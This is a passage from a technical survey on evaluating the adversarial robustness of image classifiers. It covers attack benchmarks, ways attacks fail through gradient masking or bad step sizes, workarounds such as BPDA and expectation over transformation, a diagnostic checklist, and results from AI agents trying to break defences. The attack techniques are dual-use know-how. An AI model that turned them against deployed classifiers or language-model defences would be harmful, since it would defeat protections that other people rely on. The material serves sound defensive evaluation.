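Like Szegedy and colleagues' attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum, but it uses a loss based on the margin. Both attacks repeat the whole optimisation for each weight they try. Matyasko and Chau's PDPGD attack avoids these repeats by adjusting the image and the weight on misclassification at the same time.

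FAB approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and computes the nearest point on it within the valid pixel range. It also biases its steps back towards the original image. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) works more like PGD, but it adjusts the permitted radius during the run. After a success it shrinks the radius towards the smallest successful change so far, and after a failure it enlarges it. The earlier decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) does much the same for ℓ2 alone.

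A minimum-distance attack returns one distance per image, with zero for images that the model already misclassifies. The robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε. If five images have distances of 0, 0.6, 1.5, 3 and 9 grey levels, robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 1, 40% at 2, 20% at 4 and 8, and 0% at 10. PGD would need a separate run for each budget. The distances are upper bounds on the true minimum distances, so every point on the curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

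The full curve can also change how models rank. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of their 20 models moved by at least five places. A tester who only needs the accuracy at 8/255 gains less, because the attack uses computation to shrink perturbations that were already within that limit.

### Comparisons at equal cost

New attacks often beat older ones because they use more computation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this advantage by limiting each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, two of which had standard training. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, such as PGD, they doubled or halved the budget until they had one that failed and one that succeeded, then searched between the two. They split the 2,000 passes across ten budgets, which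 left about 100 steps for each.

Their score, called optimality, compares the area under an attack's accuracy curve with the area under the best curve that all the attacks achieve together. An attack scores 100% if it finds the smallest known change for every image. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets, the averages over five networks were:

| Attack | Optimality | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6% | 626 seconds |
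| Auto-PGD, untargeted | 97.5% | 712 seconds |
| Basic iterative method | 94.6% | 692 seconds |
| PDPGD | 90.8% | 285 seconds |
| FGSM | 62.9% | 8 seconds |

The basic iterative method, published in 2016, comes within three points of the best attack. Most of the highest-ranked attacks normalise the gradient, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. Only some of them use momentum, so it is probably less important than reducing the step size.

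The same attack can perform very differently from one software library to another. For ℓ1 budgets on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART made five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the passes before the search reached smaller budgets. On ImageNet with ℓ∞ budgets, the original code scored 39.1% and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used DLR, which may explain much of the gap. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises testers to check an attack's code before relying on its results.

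Scionis and colleagues later combined minimum-distance attacks into ensembles. They chose the combinations using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. With 12,000 passes per image, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the usual ℓ2 budgets, with an average lead of 1.5 percentage points. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack led by an average of 0.2 points, and it never needed more than about 6,700 passes on these models. The ensemble also contains only gradient attacks, so it has nothing like the gradient-free Square Attack for models with misleading gradients.

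A difference of 0.2 percentage points on 1,000 images is two images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which compares attacks that change few pixels, uses a paired test for such small gaps. The test counts only the images that one attack breaks and the other doesn't. If one attack alone breaks five images and the other alone breaks two, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.45, so chance could easily explain the difference.

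### When plain PGD is enough

Plain PGD with cross-entropy is usually enough against a standardly trained model. In Durgule's study, 20 steps with three random starts caused the standardly trained network to misclassify all 10,000 test images at both budgets.

If PGD leaves more than a few percent of the images correctly classified, the tester should change the loss before adding many more steps. The tester can next run a multi-targeted attack on only those images, which takes little compute because there are few of them. Anyone claiming that a model is robust needs at least AutoAttack or an equally varied set of attacks, along with an attack designed for the model's defence.

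## How an attack can fail and make a model look robust

If an attack leaves most images correctly classified, either the model is robust or the attack failed, and the tester can't tell which from robust accuracy alone. The attack has often been at fault. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that robustness to small changes remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lack rigour.

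Someone testing an image classifier can follow a good input gradient badly, by taking too few steps or steps of the wrong size. The gradient can also be zero, random or misleading, and then a better search along it won't help. On one view, the tester only has to make sure that the gradient is smooth and that following it leads to adversarial examples.

### Networks trained on FGSM examples

A network that trains on FGSM examples can learn to classify those examples without becoming robust to anything else. Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks this way at a budget of 8/255, one of them with layers ten times as wide:

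| Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |

Both networks would have looked highly robust in a test that used only FGSM. Their accuracy was higher under attack than without it, which should have raised suspicion, because an attack that merely failed would leave accuracy unchanged. On the wide network, FGSM must have corrected the predictions for at least 4.8% of the test images, about half of those the network had misclassified.

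Kurakin and colleagues saw the same effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM computes its step from the correct label and applies one simple, predictable transformation, so during training the network can learn to identify the label from the pattern of changes. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an attacked image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it. They went back to the adversarially trained MNIST network from the 2014 FGSM paper and found that it leaked up to 79 labels in 10,000. Nobody had noticed because FGSM caused many more errors than it corrected.

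The attacker can prevent label leaking by computing the step from the model's predicted label instead of the true one. Label leaking also disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used an iterative attack, presumably because its perturbations are more varied and harder for the model to recognise.

Changing the label doesn't make a one-step attack strong enough, though. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with single steps towards the least likely class, which never use the true label. They then attacked it with one such step and with many:

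| Budget, in grey levels | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after one step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Accuracy after many steps | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Against a one-step attack, the network was slightly more accurate at a perturbation budget of 16 than at 2, a sign that the attack was missing adversarial examples. Against a many-step attack at a budget of 4, it was only two percentage points more accurate than a network with standard training.

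Overshooting can produce similar figures, as in the collapsed FGSM training that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied. To tell the two causes apart, a tester can repeat the attack with half the step length, and then with the predicted label in place of the true one. Using PGD helps prevent both problems.

### Steps that are too short

PGD can be weaker than FGSM if its steps don't add up to the budget. Ten steps of 0.01 move an input value by at most 0.1. If the budget is 0.3, PGD covers at most a third of the allowed distance, while FGSM covers all of it in one step.

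A neural network that detects intrusions in records of internet traffic provides a real case. It took normalised inputs, the budgets went up to 0.30, and each PGD run had ten steps. The last column gives accuracy averaged over the budgets:

| Attack | Greatest total movement of one value | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the full budget | 71.3% |
| PGD, steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6% |
| PGD, steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1% |
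| PGD, steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4% |
| PGD, steps of 0.05 | 0.50 | 67.9% |
| PGD, steps of 0.10 | 1.00 | 67.4% |

At a step size of 0.01, PGD looked almost five percentage points weaker than FGSM. It overtook FGSM at 0.05, where ten steps are enough to reach the edge of every budget and still change direction. Projection undoes part of a step at small budgets, but it doesn't explain the weak results, because it only clips values that have already reached the edge.

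If the step size is the budget divided by the number of steps, a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changes sign. With a budget ε of 0.30 and 10 steps, this gives steps of 0.03, while the rule of 2.5ε divided by the number of steps gives 0.075.

The tester can detect this problem by checking whether the loss was still rising when the attack stopped and how far each surviving image moved. If the largest change to an image is well below ε, the attack may not have been able to move it far enough to use the full budget. Auto-PGD avoids most of these errors.

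### Gradients that round to zero

Cross-entropy's gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident, and computers store numbers with limited precision. In the 32-bit format that most deep-learning software uses, 0.99999999 rounds to 1, and positive numbers far below 10⁻⁴⁵ round to zero.

Multiplying the cat photograph's three logits by a constant leaves the label unchanged, but it changes the derivatives of the loss with respect to those logits. A computer working in 32 bits would calculate them as follows:

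| Logits multiplied by | Logits | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, −1 | −0.295 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 20, 10, −10 | −0.000045 | 0.000045 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 20 | 40, 20, −20 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 200 | 400, 200, −200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a factor of 10, the gradient is tiny, but the attack still works because a sign step ignores the gradient's size. With a factor of 20, the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1 and its derivative becomes zero, while the derivative for "dog" stays nonzero. The attack then pushes up the score for dog without pushing down the score for cat. Its steps are as long as before but point in a worse direction, which is easy to miss because the image keeps changing.

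With a factor of 200, every derivative is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the image stays at its starting point no matter how many steps the attack takes. The four models in the table have exactly the same adversarial examples, yet the last would look far more robust than the first under PGD with cross-entropy.

Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, trained a network with its logits divided by a constant as large as 100, then removed the division for testing, which made the logits larger by the same factor. As a result, attacks that relied on the cross-entropy gradient mostly failed. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use the margin between logits instead, broke the defence.

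The margin works because its derivatives are always −1 for the correct class and +1 for the strongest wrong class, however confident the model is. Dividing the logits by a suitable constant before computing cross-entropy also helps. Switching to 64-bit numbers restores the derivative for cat at a factor of 20, but not at 200. A tester can check whether an attack has this problem by counting the images whose input gradient is zero everywhere.

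### Gradient masking

Even with exact arithmetic, some models have gradients that fail to guide the attack, although adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking.

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network that PGD failed to break even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. In the first version of their paper, they described this result as "significant resistance" to ℓ2 changes. In a later version, they concluded that PGD had greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

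The likely cause is the thresholding in the network's first layer. For example, a filter might output zero for any pixel value x below 0.5 and x − 0.5 for any value above it. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 used in training, an attacker can't raise a black pixel past the threshold, so the filter protects the network. An ℓ2 budget of 4.5 is enough to turn 20 black pixels white (√20 ≈ 4.47), and all 20 would pass through the filter. But the filter's slope is zero at a black pixel, so the gradient doesn't direct PGD to raise it.

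The boundary attack exposed the network's weakness using only predicted labels. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong.

The perturbation budget of 4.5 is about half the distance from a typical MNIST digit to one with a different label, so high accuracy at that budget was more likely due to a failed attack than a robust network.

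Decision trees show the problem clearly because their output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold. On a phishing detector built from boosted trees, an attack called ZOO, which estimates the gradient from small differences in the model's scores, left an average accuracy of 98% over a range of budgets. Square Attack, which tries larger random changes, left 36%. Raising the number of ZOO's refinement steps from 20 to 200 made no difference. The results were stable because the attack was making no progress, although stability under extra computation is usually a good sign.

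### Restoring a useful gradient

Many defences add a component with no useful gradient, such as a filter that cleans the image before it reaches the network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sets out general ways to attack such models.

A defence that rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth stops PGD, because everything from 0.45 to 0.55 becomes 0.5 and the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Yet a budget of 8/255 is enough to raise a pixel from 0.52 to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. Rounding therefore magnifies the change to this pixel to 0.1, about three times the budget, before it reaches the network.

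An attacker can get around this by running the real rounding on the forward pass and replacing it with a differentiable function on the backward pass. Because a rounded value is close to the original, the attacker can treat rounding as if it left the value unchanged and pass the gradient straight through. The resulting gradient is approximate but often points in a useful direction. Researchers call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The substitute has to resemble the component it replaces, and the attacker must still judge success on the real model.

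Random components need a different remedy. If a model shifts each image by a random amount before classifying it, the gradient from one run applies only to that shift. The attacker can average the gradients from many runs to look for a change that works on average, a method called expectation over transformation. Averaging 20 independent gradients cuts the random variation by a factor of about 4.5. A tester can detect randomness by classifying the same image repeatedly and checking whether the label or the scores vary.

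A third kind of defence runs a long computation before classifying the image, such as an optimisation that searches for a clean version of it. Backpropagating through hundreds of steps can make the gradient vanish or explode. It can be easier to search over the computation's outputs for one that the classifier gets wrong, and then find an input that leads to it.

When a defence builds on a network with usable gradients, a simpler option is to compute adversarial examples for the original network and try them on the defended one.

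### Corrections on the leaderboard

RobustBench publishes each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. For ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the two figures are almost the same, and the listed corrections are at most 0.13 percentage points. Larger gaps appear in models to which the developers added an unusual component.

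One such component is k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient doesn't reliably show how to increase it. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a network with this component to 18.50%. One run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy together with 30 runs of Square Attack reduced it to 7.40%. The true figure may be lower still, since an attack designed for this defence reduced the accuracy of a different network, which had also been adversarially trained, to 0.16%.

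Three other entries added a component to a network that was already on the leaderboard, so comparing the two versions shows what the component contributed. MeanSparse replaces activations close to their average with that average, which blocks small variations and their gradients. Stable neural ODE adds a block meant to draw slightly different inputs towards the same stable state.

| Component and original network | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known attack |
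|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

When measured with AutoAttack, all three additions made the network more robust, and the first would lead the leaderboard. Under the best known attacks, the network is less robust with any of the three than without them. The lower score for MeanSparse came from Auto-PGD with BPDA, and the one for stable neural ODE came from adding adversarial examples computed on the original network.

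These figures are all upper bounds, and the original networks may have received less scrutiny, so the figures don't prove that the components did harm. But the apparent gains of one to five points disappeared, and a fixed set of attacks was not enough to reveal that.

### A checklist

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues include a checklist for catching such mistakes. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) picks out three of the checklist's requirements: attacks adapted to the defence, a varied set of attacks, and evidence that the attacks have converged. It then uses AutoAttack on 1,024 images. AutoAttack helps with the second and third requirements, but it can't meet the first because it runs the same attacks on every model.

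The following checks cost little compared with training a model:

1. Accuracy must fall to zero as the budget grows. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so only a model that gives every image the same label could keep some accuracy. Along the way, accuracy should never rise. A curve that levels off early is also suspect, like the 2016 ImageNet attack that stalled at about 26%.
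2. Many steps must beat one step. PGD can reach any image that FGSM can, so if it does worse, the tester should look first at the step size and the loss.
3. White-box attacks must beat black-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues passes: it kept about 46% accuracy under white-box PGD and 64% under attacks computed on another network. If the order is reversed, the gradient is probably misleading.
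4. More steps and restarts must change the result very little. If doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy noticeably, the search hasn't finished.
5. The attack must do far more damage than random noise of the same size. Otherwise the gradient is contributing almost nothing.
6. Accuracy under attack must not exceed clean accuracy. The attacker can always leave an image alone if the model already misclassifies it.
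7. The attack must account for every component between the image file and the label, including any randomness. For each component that blocks the gradient, the tester needs a differentiable substitute or an attack that doesn't use gradients.

If a black-box attack lowers a model's accuracy more than white-box PGD does, the model is probably less robust than it appears under either attack. Suppose PGD leaves 60% accuracy and the black-box attack leaves 45%. Reporting 45% is more honest than reporting 60%, but a white-box attack with a working gradient should usually lower accuracy below 45%, so the tester still needs to fix the PGD attack.

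Passing every check doesn't prove that a model is robust. The tree model under ZOO would pass the fourth check, and a network's gradient can be useful for most images but not for the rest. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposes automated measurements for individual images, such as whether the gradient is missing and whether the loss was still improving when the attack ended. Measuring images individually helps because an average can hide a failure on a tenth of them.

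### Whether AI agents can run the test

Adapting an attack to each new defence takes expert time, so researchers have tried giving the job to AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code. AutoAdvExBench tests these agents on 75 implementations of image defences. Researchers' own published code and other people's reimplementations supply 51 of them, and the other 24 come from a self-study course that rewrote defences to be easy to analyse. The agent receives the defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return attacked versions of the images. It breaks a defence if accuracy on the attacked images is less than half the accuracy on the clean ones.

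Carlini and colleagues had their agent work through four tasks in the order a person would. The counts below are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model on real code in the March 2025 version:

| Task | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the model on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the model differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

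The agent failed on 20 defences before it computed any gradients, mostly because it couldn't convert complicated image processing into a form the attack could use. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

Later failures were more like the mistakes human testers make. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable operation with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels. The gradient was no longer zero, so the code ran, but the gradient was unrelated to the original operation. When a defence had misleading gradients and PGD made no progress, the agent never found the right fix.

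The final version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports better results. An ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 had the best reported result for a single agent on the real defences, at 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Opus 4 on the exercises (75% against 79%) but broke only 13% of the real defences, so success on the exercises' tidy code was a poor predictor of success on research code.

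Much stronger models have appeared since, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents designed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than thirty existing methods, and proposes this kind of automated search as a minimum test for any defence. For image classifiers, an agent is already useful when it breaks a defence, but its failure to break one is much weaker evidence, because its code may contain any of the mistakes a person's would.

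## What happens to standardly trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models

Projected gradient ascent leaves standardly trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models with almost no correct predictions at the usual perturbation budgets. Several groups have measured this since 2016 with different networks and software, and only one of the results below looks inconsistent with the others.

### Accuracy at the usual budgets

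In 2017, Mądry and colleagues attacked two standardly trained CIFAR-10 residual networks, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. MadryLab's *robustness* library lists a standardly trained ResNet-50 for each dataset, with each model's accuracy after 20 and 100 steps of PGD. RobustBench includes one standardly trained model on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for reference, and it ranks last. Kurakin and colleagues reported the 2016 ImageNet results.

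| Network | Source | Budget | Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual network | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | FGSM | 92.7% | 27.5% |
| Same | Same | ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD, probably 20 steps | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, wide version | Same | ℓ∞, 8/255 | FGSM | 95.2% | 32.7% |
| Same | Same | ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD, probably 20 steps | 95.2% | 3.5% |
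| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | MadryLab, 2019 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD, 20 or 100 steps | 95.25% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | RobustBench, as listed in 2026 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | MadryLab, 2019 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 76.13% | 0.04% |
| Same | Same | ℓ2, 0.5 | PGD, 20 steps | 76.13% | 3.35% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | Basic iterative method, 20 steps | 78.3% | 25.9% |
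| Same | Same | ℓ∞, 16/255 | Iterative, towards the least likely class, 20 steps | 78.3% | 0.7% |

Mądry and colleagues don't give the number of steps for this experiment, but the same results include an adversarially trained network with 45.8% accuracy under PGD, the figure they report elsewhere for 20 steps.

Under the ℓ∞ attacks, both ResNet-50s do worse than random guessing, which would get 10% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.1% of ImageNet images right. Taking 100 steps instead of 20 makes little difference. On ImageNet, it lowers accuracy from 0.04% to 0.03% at 4/255, and from 3.35% to 2.98% at the ℓ2 budget.

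The wide network probably keeps its 3.5% accuracy more because the attack is imperfect than because width makes it robust. RobustBench's standard model is also a wide residual network, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 0%.

In the ℓ2 result on ImageNet, the root-mean-square change is only a third of a grey level, so rounding might undo some of the successful attacks. Rounding isn't a concern at 4/255, because the attacker can change each value by whole grey levels.

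### Random noise as a control

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) has CIFAR-10 results that help show whether any disturbance of eight grey levels would make these networks misclassify images. It reports accuracy on 100 randomly changed copies of each test image, with every value moved by a uniformly random amount of up to 8/255, next to accuracy under PGD at the same budget. The last column gives the share of images that the network classified correctly on at least 99% of the random draws.

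| Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD | Right on at least 99% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Standard, on randomly perturbed images | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| Aimed at the worst few random draws | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |

Random noise lowers the standardly trained network's accuracy by three percentage points, while PGD lowers it by 93. On at least 77.9% of the test images, the network is almost always right under random noise but wrong under PGD.

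The training method in the third row nearly eliminated the damage from noise, yet the network's accuracy under PGD was still below 1%. A model's accuracy under noise is therefore a very poor guide to its adversarial robustness.

The comparison slightly favours PGD, because uniform noise within 8/255 has a root-mean-square size of 4.6 grey levels, while PGD can move every value by the full eight. But that is a factor of only 1.7. For linear classifiers, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that the random noise a classifier can tolerate is larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor of about the square root of the number of input values, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

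Adding random noise to the training images doesn't help much either. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), networks were trained this way to tell CIFAR-10 cats from aeroplanes. The noise had little effect on how many images an attacker could cause the networks to misclassify. Large noise increased the average size of the successful attacks, but it considerably lowered accuracy on clean images.

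Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet while randomly moving every pixel value up or down. Its accuracy under FGSM at 16 grey levels was 32.7%, compared with 36.7% for a network trained without this noise.

### Adversarially trained models as a control

One might also suspect the budget. If eight grey levels were enough to spoil the picture, no classifier could do well, and a score of zero would say nothing about standard training. Adversarially trained networks rule this out. MadryLab trained ResNet-50s on adversarial examples with the same hyperparameters as for standard training, and attacked both kinds with 100 steps of PGD:

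| Data and budget | Standard training: clean, attacked | Adversarial training: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 95.25%, 0.00% | 87.03%, 53.29% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.25 | 95.25%, 7.34% | 92.77%, 81.19% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.13%, 0.03% | 62.42%, 33.38% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 3.0 | 76.13%, 0.12% | 57.90%, 35.09% |

The architecture is the same in each row, so the perturbed images must still contain enough information for a ResNet-50 to classify many of them correctly. The drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training varies a lot. At the small ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised accuracy under attack by 74. On ImageNet at 4/255, it lowered clean accuracy by almost 14 points and raised accuracy under attack by 33.

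These robust accuracies are upper bounds, and they are looser than the zeros because a stronger attack can still lower them. AutoAttack lowers the first adversarially trained network's accuracy from 53.29% to 49.25%, according to RobustBench. In April 2026 the best CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. That network is much larger and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy of 93.68% is only about one percentage point below the standard model's.

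Some defences on the leaderboard provide little or no robustness, though. Four published defences scored below 1.5%, and one of those scored 0.00%, the same as an undefended model.

### How accuracy falls as the budget grows

Accuracy at 8/255 is so close to zero that it doesn't show how small a change the attacker needs. MadryLab's ℓ2 results cover smaller changes. The third column converts each budget to a root-mean-square change per colour value, assuming 224 × 224 pixels for ImageNet, so that budgets can be compared across the two datasets.

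| Data | ℓ2 budget | Average change, in grey levels | Accuracy after 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 8.66% | 7.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.28% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 4.60 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.35% | 2.98% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.44% | 0.37% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 1.31 | 0.16% | 0.14% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 1.97 | 0.13% | 0.12% |

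For both datasets, most of the drop in accuracy occurs at perturbations smaller than the one in the first row. The ImageNet network fails with a smaller change per pixel value than the CIFAR-10 network, but its task is harder and its initial accuracy is lower, so some of its correct predictions probably had narrow margins.

Standard models keep a useful share of their predictions only at even smaller budgets. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image encoders, from ResNets to recent transformers. An encoder turns an image into a list of features, and they trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They chose an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, half of MadryLab's smallest for ImageNet, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.375/255 so that some predictions would survive a short attack.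 At these budgets, only two of the encoders kept less than 5% of their predictions after 50 steps.

Rounding pixel values to 8 bits would completely erase that ℓ∞ attack, so these budgets matter for comparing models but much less for assessing the risk from uploaded image files.

At such budgets, the number of steps starts to matter. Huang and colleagues counted an image as surviving if the correct class still scored higher than the class that originally came second. With five restarts at each of two step sizes, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct predictions after 10 steps and 8.4% after 200. Going from 10 to 200 steps lowered this figure by only two percentage points for another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, but by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 encoders.

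They trace this to how much the attack gains by changing direction. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 3 logits, and the gradient at the original image predicts that one step will reduce the lead by 2. Dividing everything by that prediction gives

m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ

where m is the lead after the attack. The clean lead λ is 3/2 = 1.5. If the single step actually reduces the lead by only 1.6, the shortfall κ is (2 − 1.6)/2 = 0.2. If ten steps reduce it by 2.6, the extra gain ρ, which they call drift, is (2.6 − 1.6)/2 = 0.5. The result is m = 0.2, and the image survives. If 200 steps reduce the lead by 3.4, then ρ is 0.9 and m is −0.2, so the prediction flips.

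An encoder's median drift after ten steps predicted its later collapse well, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The ten-step survival rate had almost no correlation with collapse (−0.006). If a tester could run the long attack on only 11 encoders and chose those with the highest drift, all 11 would be among the 17 fragile ones, compared with five if the tester chose by survival rate.

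The long attack took 41 hours of GPU time for the whole pool, and the short one took about two. Even 200 steps weren't always enough. In a further test on five encoders, 500 steps broke 27.9% of the surviving images that had both a large shortfall and a large drift.

The earlier rule that plain PGD is enough for a standardly trained model therefore holds at the usual budgets, but near the point where accuracy reaches zero, a standard model needs as careful an attack as a robust one. Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the number of steps as well as against the budget, and ViT-B/16 is an example of why both plots are useful.

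### The 2016 Inception result

The basic iterative method left Inception v3 with 25.9% accuracy at a budget of 16 grey levels, four times the budget at which MadryLab's ResNet-50 kept 0.04%. The full results from Kurakin and colleagues include top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five highest:

| Budget, in grey levels | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
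| Basic iterative, top-1 | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative, top-5 | 43.1% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| Towards the least likely class, top-1 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Towards the least likely class, top-5 | 49.3% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

With the same budget, step size and number of steps, the least-likely-class attack broke nearly all of the quarter of images that the network still classified correctly under the basic method, so its true robust accuracy at a budget of 16 is at most 0.7%. Four Inception models tested on 1,000 images showed a similar gap, with 21% to 27% accuracy under the basic method and at most 1% under the least-likely-class attack.

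At a budget of 16, the basic method pushed the right class out of the top five for 71.2% of the images and left it in first place for 25.9%. The right class ranked second to fifth for only 2.9%. The attack therefore seems to have either worked completely or failed completely on almost every image, since an attack that was only slightly too weak should leave the right class in second or third place for many images.

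Neither of the two 2016 papers that report the stall explains it, and no explanation seems to have been published since. The hypothesis here involves label smoothing, which is normally used to train Inception v3 and lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 1. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the target as 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each of the others, where K is the number of classes. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the correct class has a target of 0.9001.

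The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its target. With ordinary labels, this is never positive for the correct class, so an attack that increases the loss always pushes the correct logit down. With smoothed labels, if the network is 95% confident in the correct class and the target is 0.9001, the derivative is 0.95 − 0.9001, or about 0.05, so the attack pushes the correct logit up. The loss rises because the network's confidence moves further above the target, but each step makes the image less likely to be misclassified.

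If the attack used the smoothed loss, that would explain the whole pattern. Images initially classified correctly with high confidence would stay correctly classified, and a larger budget would only increase that confidence. The least-likely-class attack would be unaffected, since lowering the smoothed loss for a wrong label still raises that label's probability to about 0.9.

The evidence on whether it did is mixed. In the paper with the table above, Kurakin and colleagues define the loss as "the cost function used to train the model", and say that training used label smoothing by default. But in their other 2016 paper, which reports the same stall, they define the loss as the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, without smoothing. Anyone with the original code could quickly test this by checking whether the correct class's probability rises during the attack on images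 that the model still classifies correctly afterward.

Label smoothing during training may also make the network itself harder to attack, whatever loss the attacker uses. On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues found that a wide network trained with label smoothing kept 75.10% accuracy under PGD, while the same architecture without it kept none. An attack with better starting points reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 0.15%, so it wasn't robust either. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) also reports that label smoothing, combined with single-step adversarial training, can make PGD fail.

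However, Fu and colleagues saw a strong effect only when α exceeded 0.3, and they used 0.9 in their main experiments. Inception's usual value is 0.1. Vanishing gradients are an even less likely explanation, because label smoothing discourages the extreme confidence that makes gradients round to zero.

### CLIP and vision-language models

Many recent systems use an image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class and picks the closest, so it needs no training on the dataset being classified. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports that ten steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255 reduced an undefended CLIP model's accuracy from 85.12% to 0.74% on CIFAR-10, and from 57.14% to 0.26% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

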